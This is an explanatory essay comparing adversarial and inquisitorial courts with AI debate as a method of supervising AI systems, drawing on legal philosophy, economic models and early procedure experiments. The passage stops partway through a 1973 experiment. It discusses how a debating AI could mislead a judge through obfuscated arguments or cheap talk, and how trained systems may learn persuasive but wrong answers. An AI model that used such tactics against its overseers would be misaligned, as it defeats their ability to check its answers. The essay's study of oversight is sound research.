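# Adversarial legal procedure as a precedent for AI debate: how well opposing advocates bring out the truth

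## What do adversarial courts, inquisitorial courts and AI debate ask of a judge?

In adversarial procedure, the parties to a legal dispute gather and present the evidence, and a neutral decision-maker chooses between their cases. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries work this way. In inquisitorial procedure, the usual form in continental Europe, a judge or other neutral official directs the investigation and the questioning. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge decides which is right.

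All three arrangements leave the decision to someone who did not see the events or could not work out the answer alone. For centuries, common-law courts have had rival advocates argue before a fact-finder (the judge or jury that decides what happened), while AI debate has been tested for only a few years. The courts' record is a natural place to look for warnings and reassurance about AI debate, if the judge's task is similar in both.

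### One stabbing in two kinds of court

Suppose a man stabs another in a fight outside a bar. He admits the stabbing but says he was defending himself. A bystander saw part of the fight, and the angle of the wound may show which man was moving forward.

In England and the United States, the police investigate and pass what they find to a prosecutor, who has to prove the charge. The defence lawyer investigates separately, looking for witnesses the police missed, and also relies on disclosure, the prosecution's duty to show the other side relevant evidence before trial. The legal ethicist Freedman (1998) points out in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* that American professional standards require the defence lawyer to investigate even when the client has admitted guilt to the lawyer, because the client may be wrong about what the law counts as guilt.

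At trial the prosecutor calls the bystander and asks the questions. The defence lawyer then cross-examines the bystander, asking questions meant to expose gaps, errors or lies. Each side may hire its own pathologist, so the jury may have to choose between two readings of the same wound. The judge rules on points of law and on what the jury may hear, and rarely questions a witness. In a trial without a jury, the judge also decides the facts. Jurors start knowing nothing of the case, cannot call witnesses themselves, and usually give no reasons for their verdict. Freedman describes the decision-maker in such a system as "impartial and relatively passive".

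In France, an attempted murder case goes to an investigating judge, the *juge d'instruction*, who questions the suspect and the bystander, orders searches, appoints the pathologist, and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. The prosecution and defence can ask for further steps. The results go into a written file. A different judge reads the file before the trial, then presides and leads the questioning, and the lawyers add their own questions. Professional judges and jurors reach the verdict together. Germany abolished its investigating judges in the 1970s, and the prosecutor now leads the investigation, with a legal duty to look into whatever favours the suspect. At trial, the judges call the witnesses, choose the expert and ask the first questions. Professional and lay judges vote on the verdict.

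A continental judge has a harder job than an English juror. The juror has to compare two finished cases, while a German presiding judge has to decide which questions are worth asking, ask them, and keep an open mind about a defendant whose file the judge has already read.

Few courts are purely adversarial or purely inquisitorial. In 2005, French investigating judges took on about 33,000 new cases, while French courts gave 1.1 million criminal rulings. The police, supervised by prosecutors, investigated nearly all the other cases. At trial in France, prosecution and defence argue against each other much as they would in London. In the United States, most criminal cases end in a plea bargain, in which the accused admits guilt in return for a lighter sentence, so no jury hears the evidence. New York City also has a traffic tribunal where the adjudicator questions the witnesses.

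Lind, Thibaut and Walker ran some of the early experiments on legal procedure. Their paper *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973) classifies legal systems by whom the lawyers serve. In its adversary system, both lawyers work for a client. In its inquisitorial system, both work for the court, roughly as Soviet criminal lawyers did. The paper classes German criminal courts as mixed, because the defence lawyer serves the accused while the prosecutor is less of an advocate than an American one. This classification is convenient for experiments, but it leaves out the judge's own power to investigate, which most people would consider central to the distinction.

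### Fuller's defence and Frank's attack

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, gave the classic defence of partisan advocates. In a 1958 report for the American bar and law schools, he argued that a judge who investigates alone must form a theory of the case early to know what to look for, and then tends to interpret later evidence in light of that theory. He thought that two advocates committed to opposite sides keep the judge from settling on an answer before hearing the best case for each.

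*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) argues that the defining feature of a court is that it guarantees the people affected a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at an art exhibition must also be impartial, but need not hear arguments from the exhibitors. Fuller also thought courts were unfit for problems he called polycentric, or many-centred, such as dividing a collection of paintings that a will left to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so neither side has a clear issue to argue.

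Jerome Frank, an American appeals judge, took the opposite view about advocates. A chapter of his book *Courts on Trial* (1949) contrasts the "fight theory" of trials with the "truth theory", and Bankowski (1981), in *The value of truth*, calls it a "slashing attack" on adversarial trial. Frank argued that lawyers try to win, that they handle witnesses in ways that distort what the witnesses know, and that a fact-finder given two distorted accounts can't be sure of finding the truth in either. He wanted to reform how trial courts gather facts.

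Their disagreement depends on how soon a lone investigator settles on a conclusion and how much of the truth comes out when the people presenting the case want to win. Neither man tested these questions by experiment. Common-law courts also have purposes other than finding the truth. Freedman treats the American system mainly as a set of rights that protect the individual against the state, including the right to make the government prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A procedure that lets some guilty people go free may be working as its designers intended, which makes it harder to treat the courts' record as a test of truth-finding alone.

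### How AI debate works

The proposal came from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. Their game has five steps:

1. Both AI systems see a question, *q*.
2. Each states an answer, *a*₀ and *a*₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which system wins.
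5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge needs an instruction as well, such as to choose the system that said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Feeling certain is not a reason for the judge to stop, since the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport and sure of Alaska just after.

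The debate follows one line through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the judge has to assess only the point where that line ends. Beaches, temperatures and the merits of Hawaii never come up. The reasoning is that a strong opponent would have attacked elsewhere if there had been a better place to do so. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go cannot evaluate the moves but can see who won. In an idealised version of debate, a judge with limited powers can settle questions far beyond what that judge could check alone.

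Training uses self-play, in which a system repeatedly debates a copy of itself and each verdict serves as the reward used to adjust it. As one side improves, the other faces a harder opponent. Because human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, a user may need only the answer, without a debate. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that experiments must determine whether this holds in a given setting.

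A court's verdict is meant to settle the case at hand, but it can also change how people act in later cases. Freedman retells how defence lawyers in one community kept objecting that narcotics charges rested on the word of a single police officer. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their drug purchases with hidden transmitters and marked money. In AI debate, the main purpose of the judge's verdict is to train the debaters.

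Debaters can also show the judge evidence, which must be impossible to fake. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. In a game that Irving and colleagues built for human players, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can infer that her claim is probably true, and so can reach a decision without seeing most of the evidence.

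### Consultancy, the comparison condition

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues alone before the judge. The expert has a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The judge knows the odds but not whether the expert's answer is right.

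The questions were about science-fiction stories that the experts could read but the judge could not. In a debate, each expert could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as verbatim. A lone consultant had twice both limits, so that the judge could receive the same amount of text per round in either format. The judge could question the experts, which a juror seldom can, and chose when to stop.

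After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer instead of simply naming a winner. The final score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50 per cent scores −1, one who puts 90 per cent on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90 per cent on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. The rule rewards judges for reporting their doubt honestly, whereas a criminal jury must turn its doubt into a verdict under a standard of proof that deliberately favours the accused.

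Consultancy simulates a risk in ordinary AI training, where human raters reward answers that sound right, so the system may learn to give such answers whether or not they are correct. Its closest legal equivalent is a hearing where only one party's lawyer appears, not an inquisitorial court. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy in this experiment, which is evidence that a second advocate helps when the first is unreliable. The result doesn't show how either method would compare with a neutral investigator.

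### The parts of a trial and the parts of a debate

| Part | Adversarial trial | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | A lawyer for each party | Each of the two AI systems |
| Witness | A person who testifies under oath and answers both sides' questions | No separate role: the debaters make the factual claims themselves |
| Exhibit | A document or object that both sides can examine | A verified quotation, pixel or other fragment of the source |
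| Fact-finder | A jury, or a judge sitting alone | A human judge, or a model that predicts human verdicts |
| Sanction | Losing the case; prosecution for perjury; professional discipline | Losing the debate, and with it the reward in training |

The comparison between courts and AI debate is weakest in the witness row. A trial lawyer argues from what other people saw, but an AI debater has first-hand knowledge of the source material it argues about, so the advocate must answer any questions.

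The penalty for misleading the judge also differs. Irving and colleagues want judges to punish misleading statements once the opponent has exposed them. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule that a debater caught in a lie must lose, because honest human debaters sometimes misread the story, but their judges still tended to decide against anyone caught in an obvious lie.

The original 2018 proposal also differs from a trial in letting debaters choose their own answers. A defence lawyer has to argue for the accused whatever the facts are, but the debaters may both choose the true answer, so the rules don't require either of them to deceive the judge. This freedom also eases the difficulty Fuller found in the museum case, because a debater can respond to a poor division of the paintings by proposing a better one, though the judge must still be able to compare the two. Michael and colleagues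 assigned the sides to be sure of having a wrong answer to test, so their experiment is closer to a courtroom than the original proposal is.

AI debate also changes how the judge weighs arguments. Jurors consider the evidence as a whole, so a prosecution can survive the loss of one weak witness. In the 2018 game, a debater wins by showing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. Irving and colleagues concede that judges may find this unnatural, and that it works badly for a case built from many weak clues unless the debaters state their confidence in each clue. They also want the judge to reward a debater who shows that nobody can yet know the answer. A criminal court has no comparable verdict and acquits in such cases.

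### Who has compared them

In their original proposal for AI debate, Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy because lawyers and experts explain technical matters to judges and juries who know nothing about the field. They wrote that knowing when legal argument leads to the truth would help in designing AI debates.

Michael and colleagues reviewed the complaints of the adversarial system's critics, including Frank. These critics argued that results depend on the lawyers' skill and tricks. American prosecutors have more money than the defence, and they have help from the police and forensic laboratories. Lawyers withhold evidence to surprise their opponents at trial. Trials become so long and costly that lawyers settle for plea bargains that may not serve their clients. The two sides' partisan accounts of the facts may also both be distorted.

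Some of this may not carry over to AI debate. A developer can put the same model on both sides, which removes the gap in skill, and a long debate between machines costs little compared with a long trial. Michael and colleagues also argue against copying the continental courts, because an AI system could serve as a neutral magistrate only if its developers had already trained it to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve. The neutrality of continental courts, to the extent they have it, comes from a judge's office, career and professional training, and developers cannot assume that a machine has an equivalent.

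Frank's own complaint is the hardest to fix through design, because matching the debaters does nothing to make either account true. Michael and colleagues regard it as an open question whether weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth. They add that Frank also doubted the judges and thought their decisions rested partly on motivated reasoning. The law of evidence also allows for flawed judgment. Many of its rules exclude relevant material that jurors would probably misjudge, and the designers of a debate could bar some kinds of argument for the same reason.

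## Why might opposing advocates bring out the truth, and when should they fail?

Neither Fuller nor Frank specified the conditions under which a contest between advocates should work. Since the 1980s, economists have tried to specify them by treating a trial as a game in which two parties who know the facts try to sway a judge who doesn't. They usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Their answers differ widely, mostly because in some models the parties can hide evidence but not invent it, while in others they can lie, either freely or at a cost.

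### Evidence that parties can hide but not fake

In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published one of the most favourable results for adversarial procedure. Suppose a supplier sues a customer over an unpaid bill, and both have the delivery records, which show that the customer owes £50,000. Neither can forge a record, but either can withhold it. If the judge is about to award £70,000, the customer can save £20,000 by producing the records. If the judge is about to award £30,000, the supplier can gain £20,000 by producing them. Any wrong award would leave one side worse off than the correct award, and that side can use the records to correct it.

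*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a yes-or-no decision. Each party can disclose exact evidence, vague evidence or nothing, but cannot submit evidence that rules out the truth. With two opposed parties, the judge decides correctly in every equilibrium. With only one party, the judge can go wrong, but only when that party wants a different decision from the one a fully informed judge would make. For example, a lone supplier will prove its case if it deserves to win, but if it deserves to lose it will keep quiet, and there will be no opponent to present the evidence against it.

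A judge who hears only one party can sometimes deal with withheld evidence by assuming that it is bad for that party. To do that, the judge has to know what evidence the party could have produced. With two opposed parties, the judge only has to recognise a conclusive document when one of them shows it, which is much easier for a lay judge (one without expertise in the matter).

The result holds only if the party that an error would hurt has the evidence and sees the error coming. The two parties must also disagree about the point at issue. A couple who both want a quick divorce, for example, may give the judge the same false account of their marriage. Finally, disclosing evidence must be cheap. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that when disclosure costs money, each party may disclose less because the other can do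 it, and an extra party can leave the judge worse off.

### What a judge can learn from silence

In practice, a party may stay silent because it has no evidence or because its evidence would hurt its case. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who relies on two interested parties, and found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator would be as well informed, on average, as the parties.

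A simplified example shows how one side's silence can help the judge. Suppose a company sues a former customer, and each is equally likely to be in the right. The company keeps full records and has a 90 per cent chance of holding proof of what happened, while the customer has a 10 per cent chance. Each shows the proof only if it helps their own case. When both stay silent, the judge should find for the customer, because a company with a good case could probably have proved it. The judge then errs only when the company is in the right but lacks proof, which happens in 5 per cent of all cases. A neutral investigator with a 50 per cent chance of finding the proof, the average of the parties' chances, has to guess in the other half of cases and so errs in 25 per cent of all cases.

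Shin traces the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. In the example, two parties with a 50 per cent chance each would do no better than the investigator. If their chances were 90 and 10 per cent instead, the average would be the same, but the error rate would fall from 25 to 5 per cent.

To draw the right conclusion from silence, the judge has to know which side is better informed. A judge who wrongly thought that the customer kept the records would find for the company whenever both were silent, and would err in 45 per cent of cases. The law sometimes forbids drawing any such conclusion. For example, American jurors may not treat a criminal defendant's choice not to testify as evidence of guilt.

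### When lying is free

Now suppose the supplier and the customer have no records, only their word. If the judge raised the award whenever the supplier claimed a larger debt, the supplier would claim a larger debt whatever the truth. The judge therefore learns nothing from the claim, or from the customer's denial. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them and the judge cannot check them. When both parties know the same things and each wants to win regardless of the facts, the judge should ignore what they both say.

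*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI debate. It models two debaters who have opposite goals and can say anything without penalty, and proves that hearing the debate cannot lower the error rate the judge can guarantee. The proof assumes the debaters can only talk, so it doesn't cover debates in which they can show the judge verified quotations.

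Even with cheap talk, there is sometimes an equilibrium in which the judge does not ignore the parties. Sanesi and Vaccari describe one in which advisers are biased but sometimes agree. For example, a patient might consult a surgeon who is too inclined to operate and a physician who is too inclined to prescribe drugs. In the clearest cases both recommend surgery, or both advise against it, and the patient can safely follow them. When they disagree, the patient at least knows that the case is not clear, and may turn down an operation that the surgeon alone would have persuaded them to have. Making the physician more biased never helps the patient in this model, because the two advisers then agree on surgery less often. A plaintiff who always wants more money and a defendant who always wants to pay less never agree, so they cannot help the judge in this way.

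Opposed parties can also be useful if they know different things. *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (2022) describes a manager who must assign an unpleasant task to one of two teams, each with some private information about who should do it. The manager's payoff is 0 with none of this information and 1 with all of it. The best rules the manager can announce in advance achieve a payoff of one half. Even a manager who cannot commit to rules learns some of the information, because the manager's strategy puts the teams in a game like matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither team can tell which message will help it without knowing what the other will send. Two copies of one AI model given the same source would not have such separate knowledge.

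### When lying has a price

Most evidence in court is neither impossible to fake nor free to fake. A false story takes work to support, and an expert may charge more to defend a strained opinion. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, built a model around such costs. If the true damages are *x* and the plaintiff claims *x*ₐ, presenting the claim costs the plaintiff

*c* + ½(*x*ₐ − *x*)²,

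where *c* is the fixed cost of presenting any case at all. The defendant faces the same costs for understating the damages. Both parties know the true figure, and the judge knows that both have reason to distort it.

If the judge hears only the plaintiff, each extra pound claimed adds a pound to the award. The plaintiff exaggerates until claiming a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens 1 unit above the truth. The judge expects this, subtracts 1 and awards the right amount. If the judge hears both parties and averages their figures, each extra pound claimed moves the award by only 50 pence. The plaintiff then overstates by 0.5 units, the defendant understates by the same amount, and the average is again correct.

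In this model, hearing a second party does not improve accuracy, since the judge gets the right answer either way. It does reduce the total amount the parties waste on distortion, from 0.5 to 0.25. But two parties pay the fixed cost *c* twice, so hearing both is cheaper only when *c* is below 0.25. Emons and Fluet use this result to qualify an objection by the economist Gordon Tullock, who thought adversarial courts inferior because both sides spend money on misleading evidence.

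Emons and Fluet also let the parties speak in turn, as AI debaters do. Both parties then tell the truth in one equilibrium, because the first speaker knows that any exaggeration will provoke the second to exaggerate the other way. The equilibrium with distortions of 0.5 also remains, and Emons and Fluet admit that it is unclear why the parties would settle on the honest one.

*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009), a companion paper, models parties who choose whether to testify. In equilibrium they never both do. If the true figure is close to what the judge already expected, both stay silent and the judge makes a small error. If it is far off, the party it favours testifies and exaggerates, and the judge corrects for the exaggeration. The paper compares this with an inquisitorial procedure in which the judge decides whom to hear but still relies on the parties'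 testimony and does not investigate. The inquisitorial procedure does better when accuracy matters very little, because the judge can save money by hearing nobody, and when it matters a great deal, because the judge can insist on testimony. In between, the adversarial procedure can be better, because parties go to the expense of testifying only in unusual cases.

These judges can undo the exaggeration because they know exactly what it costs the parties. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies a judge who must choose between two options, and finds that the parties unpredictably mix truthful reports with false ones. The judge learns the truth only some of the time, more often in clear-cut cases. Shin had suspected that his result in favour of adversarial procedure depended on judges being able to verify the evidence. Vaccari confirms this, showing that the inquisitorial procedure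 can be superior when judges can't verify it.

Sanesi and Vaccari add that a second, opposing source helps the judge if that source loses enough by lying. A source that loses little by lying still restrains the first one, but it also introduces its own errors.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In several of these models, the parties already know the facts. In most real cases, someone has to find the witness or commission the test, and will do so only if they have a reason to. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that two partisans can be easier to motivate than one impartial investigator.

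In the case of the stabbing outside the bar, suppose a search for evidence against the accused has a 50 per cent chance of success, and so does a search for evidence in his favour. If only one search succeeds, its finding changes the decision, but if both succeed, the findings cancel out and the decision stays the same.

Now suppose the court rewards a lone investigator whenever the findings change the decision. One search earns the reward half the time. Two searches also earn it half the time, because there is a 25 per cent chance that only the first succeeds and a 25 per cent chance that only the second does. The second search therefore doesn't raise the investigator's chance of being paid. An investigator who has already found evidence for one side also has a reason to hide any evidence for the other, because presenting both would leave the decision unchanged. If the court paid for an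 unchanged decision as well, it would reward an investigator who had not searched at all.

With two advocates, each earns a reward when the decision moves in their client's favour. An advocate who doesn't search has no chance of earning it, while one who does has a 25 per cent chance even if the opponent searches too. Both therefore have a reason to search if the reward is large enough to justify the work, and the court gets both searches.

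The argument assumes that the court can reward people only for the decision, not for the evidence they bring. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, allows payment for information and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. A salaried French investigating judge fits the theory less well than a consultant paid by results. AI debate fits the theory better than most courts do, because debaters are rewarded in training according to the judge's verdict.

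### The best of nine against the best of one

Advocates who search hard for evidence can also search selectively. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares two ways of estimating the truth. In its model, an adversarial court relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each party, while an idealised inquisitorial court averages the evidence it collects. The parties have the advantage of knowing more about the case, and the inquisitorial court has the advantage of being neutral.

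Suppose the right figure for damages is 50, and an honest appraisal is equally likely to land anywhere from 0 to 100. The plaintiff and the defendant each commission nine appraisals. The plaintiff shows the court the highest of its nine, and the defendant shows the lowest. On average, the highest of *n* such appraisals is 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1) and the lowest is 100/(*n* + 1), so the court can expect reports of 90 and 10. Both are badly misleading, but their midpoint is the right figure, 50.

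If the defendant can afford only one appraisal, it will be 50 on average. The plaintiff's report is still 90, so the midpoint rises to 70 even though nobody has lied or forged anything. A neutral expert who averaged all ten appraisals would expect to get 50.

A judge who knew how many appraisals each side commissioned, and how widely honest appraisals vary, could correct for this. The highest of nine appraisals is on average 40 too high, so the judge would subtract 40 from the plaintiff's figure and leave the defendant's alone, which gives a midpoint of 50. If the plaintiff disclosed only three of the nine, the judge would subtract only 25, and the midpoint would be 57.5 instead of 50. How well the correction works therefore depends on how much the judge knows about the appraisals that were never submitted.

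When the two sides search equally, the adversarial court can even be slightly more accurate. With nine appraisals a side, the midpoint's typical error (its standard deviation) is about 6.4 points, compared with 6.8 for the average of all eighteen. This happens because the appraisals are spread evenly between firm limits, which makes the extremes fairly predictable. If the appraisals followed a bell curve instead, the extremes would be less predictable, and the midpoint's typical error would be about 1.8 times that of the average. Kobayashi and Froeb likewise conclude that neither regime is always better.

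*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models jurors who start out biased and treat selected evidence as if it were a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet object that a court which simply averages what it hears is too naive to allow a fair comparison of procedures.

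Even when both sides have all the evidence, they can argue about what it means. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, study a court that must choose between two interpretations of the same evidence. If the court can always tell which one fits better, both parties offer the best-fitting interpretation, because anything more self-serving would lose. If the court makes mistakes, the plaintiff wins with probability

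*L*ₚ^λ / (*L*ₚ^λ + *L*_d^λ),

where *L*ₚ and *L*_d measure how well the plaintiff's and the defendant's interpretations fit the evidence, and λ is the court's power to tell them apart. Suppose the plaintiff's interpretation fits four times as well. At λ = 0 the court is tossing a coin, at λ = 1 the plaintiff wins 80 per cent of the time, and at λ = 3 more than 98 per cent. Because a weaker interpretation sometimes wins, both sides stretch theirs. If the two sides face different trade-offs between credibility and reward, the verdict leans on average towards the side with the less likely and more extreme one. The bias fades as the court becomes more discerning or the evidence accumulates.

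This is the legal model closest to the original AI debate game, in which both debaters may choose their own answers. They would tend towards the same correct answer if the judge were good enough, but would have a reason to exaggerate if the judge were poor.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Irving and colleagues start from the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They support it with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them.

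They replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can solve only fairly easy problems. With one adviser, it can also settle problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a large sudoku.

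Adding an opponent lets the judge decide still harder questions. If Alice makes a claim *x* and Bob replies with *y*, Alice wins under perfect play when there is some *x* that the judge would accept whatever *y* Bob chose. Each further round adds another "there is some claim" or "whatever the reply" to this condition. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include working out perfect play in many board games that limit the number of moves.

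For example, Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She says four from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are two.
2. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice says one from 8 to 11, which is true, and two from 12 to 15, where there is one.
3. Bob challenges 12 to 15. Alice says one from 12 to 13, which is true, and one from 14 to 15, where there are none.
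4. Bob challenges 14 to 15, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge only had to check that Alice's figures added up and test one number, rather than count all the primes. Doubling the range adds one more challenge, so about twenty challenges are enough for a million numbers. If Alice gives the true count at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

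According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect play leads to the right answer. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie. A weaker Bob might know that the total was wrong without finding the error, and Alice could then win with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument whose flaw the opponent cannot locate. The theorem also assumes that the judge is suited to the problem and never misapplies the rules.

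Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They worry that human judges may favour conclusions they already believe, and that debate may work only with judges above some threshold of ability. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that such biases directly challenge the premise, because they can make a false claim easier to defend than to refute.

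The theorem also leaves open how debaters would learn to play perfectly. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the 2018 proposal mentions a zero-sum game without analysing it. Later theorists have set stricter standards. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts debate rules as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Under its proposed rules, every dishonest strategy has a reply that defeats it, but finding that reply may be complicated. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes rules under which, on every question, each debater's best strategy is to play honestly and correctly, whatever the other does. It concludes that theorists can make further progress only if they stop treating human judgement as a black box.

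### How the assumptions compare

| Model | What a party may do | What the opponent must be able to do | What the judge must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Hide evidence but not fake it | Produce the decisive evidence | Recognise it |
| Shin | Stay silent | Produce any helpful proof it holds | Know how well informed each side is |
| Emons and Fluet | Exaggerate at a cost | Exaggerate at the same cost | Know what exaggeration costs |
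| Kobayashi and Froeb | Show only its best finding | Search about as often | Know how much each side searched, if they searched unequally |
| PSPACE theorem | Say anything | Find the flaw in any false claim | Check one small step without error |

Debaters in the PSPACE theorem can lie as freely as in cheap talk, but the theorem reaches the opposite conclusion because the debate ends in something the judge can check. For example, Alice can say anything about the primes below 16, but the judge can check that 15 is not prime. The theorem resembles Milgrom and Roberts's argument in this respect, except that only the last step has to be impossible to fake.

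In return, it requires much more of the opponent. Bob has to find the error in any false calculation Alice can devise, at every stage, whereas Milgrom and Roberts's customer needs only to hold a record and see that it would help. Using the same AI model on both sides would help prevent the imbalance in the nine-against-one example, but it would not guarantee that either copy could find the other's errors.

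Many court disputes can't be reduced to a step that a judge can check. If the man outside the bar says he feared for his life, lawyers can test his story against the wound and the bystander's account, but no series of challenges can reduce his fear to something that can be checked directly, like the number 15. The jury may have only his word that he was afraid, and how much they should trust it depends on the consequences he would face for lying and whether the prosecutor can expose a lie.

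## Which procedure came closer to the truth in controlled experiments?

Only a few experiments have tested whether people behave as the economic models assume. The psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and Allan Lind, then a graduate student, ran the first at the University of North Carolina in the early 1970s. They measured how well judges resisted bias and what evidence the judges received. A later series by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared the accuracy of decisions and found that neither procedure was consistently more accurate.

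### Judges who expected a guilty defendant

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested Fuller's claim that two advocates keep a judge from settling on an answer too early. They wrote fifty short factual statements about a tavern brawl in which a man had used force against someone who attacked him. Half suggested lawful self-defence, and half suggested that he went too far. College students acted as judges. Before the hearing, the experimenters led half of them to expect that the defendant was guilty.

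In the adversarial version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" read out the 25 damaging statements, and a student at a table marked "defense" read out the 25 favourable ones. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all 50, still in two groups. The judges listened without asking questions, then decided whether the force was lawful.

The number of presenters made no significant difference among judges with no prior expectation, but significantly more of those who expected guilt convicted after hearing one presenter than after hearing two. The gap was widest partway through, when the judges with a single presenter had heard only the damaging statements. This fits Fuller's argument. Seeing a second advocate waiting to speak may give a judge a reason to delay deciding.

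### Damaška's objections

Mirjan Damaška, a scholar of comparative law at the University of Pennsylvania, admired the experiment's ingenuity but thought it had little to do with finding the truth. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), he pointed out that the judges never had to decide whether a statement was true. They apparently took all fifty statements as established and decided only whether the facts amounted to lawful self-defence. He compared this to hearing the lawyers' closing speeches, which continental courts also hear from both sides.

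There was also no correct verdict, because with 25 statements on each side nobody could say whether the defendant had acted lawfully. The judges who followed their expectation of guilt may therefore have been right. A procedure that makes judges slower to convict should reduce wrongful convictions, but it may also lead them to acquit more guilty people and make more mistakes in total. Damaška suspected that the evenly balanced evidence had given bias unusual influence. He thought the difference between the two versions might disappear if the judges had to apply the reasonable-doubt standard.

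Damaška's main complaint was that the inquisitorial judge in the experiment only listened. He thought the essence of inquisitorial procedure is that the person who decides also questions the witnesses and tries to reconstruct the whole story, and that without this the procedure loses every advantage it might have.

The experiments also leave out the main danger of having a judge investigate. Damaška agreed with Fuller that leading an inquiry can bias a judge, but the experimenters introduced the bias themselves in both kinds of hearing, so their results can't show whether investigating causes it.

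The psychologists knew that their inquisitorial judge was passive, but thought the simulation still represented "considerable movement" towards the pure type. In their 1973 paper they added that real inquisitorial courts rely on lawyers for much of their evidence, so comparing different kinds of lawyers is relevant to those courts too. They could also have said that a simple design makes it easier to identify a cause. If the two hearings had differed in whether the judge was active, whether there was a case file and whether witnesses were cross-examined, nobody could have told which difference changed the verdicts.

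There is still no correct verdict to compare the results against. Damaška was willing to accept the narrower conclusion that, in close cases, hearing opposing summaries of established facts counters an expectation of guilt better than hearing one person summarise both sides. This may still matter for AI debate, where the debaters sometimes agree on a text's contents but argue over its meaning.

### What partisan lawyers look for and pass on

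In their 1973 experiment, Lind and colleagues studied lawyers instead of judges, using a similar case. Adams and Zemp, old friends who gambled together, met at a tavern to talk. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used more force than he needed.

In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers, working in separate cubicles. Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case with points. They believed leftover points would raise their pay, so they had a reason to save them. Each new fact cost more points than the last, much as a real investigator finds the easy evidence first. The students then chose which facts to send to the judge.

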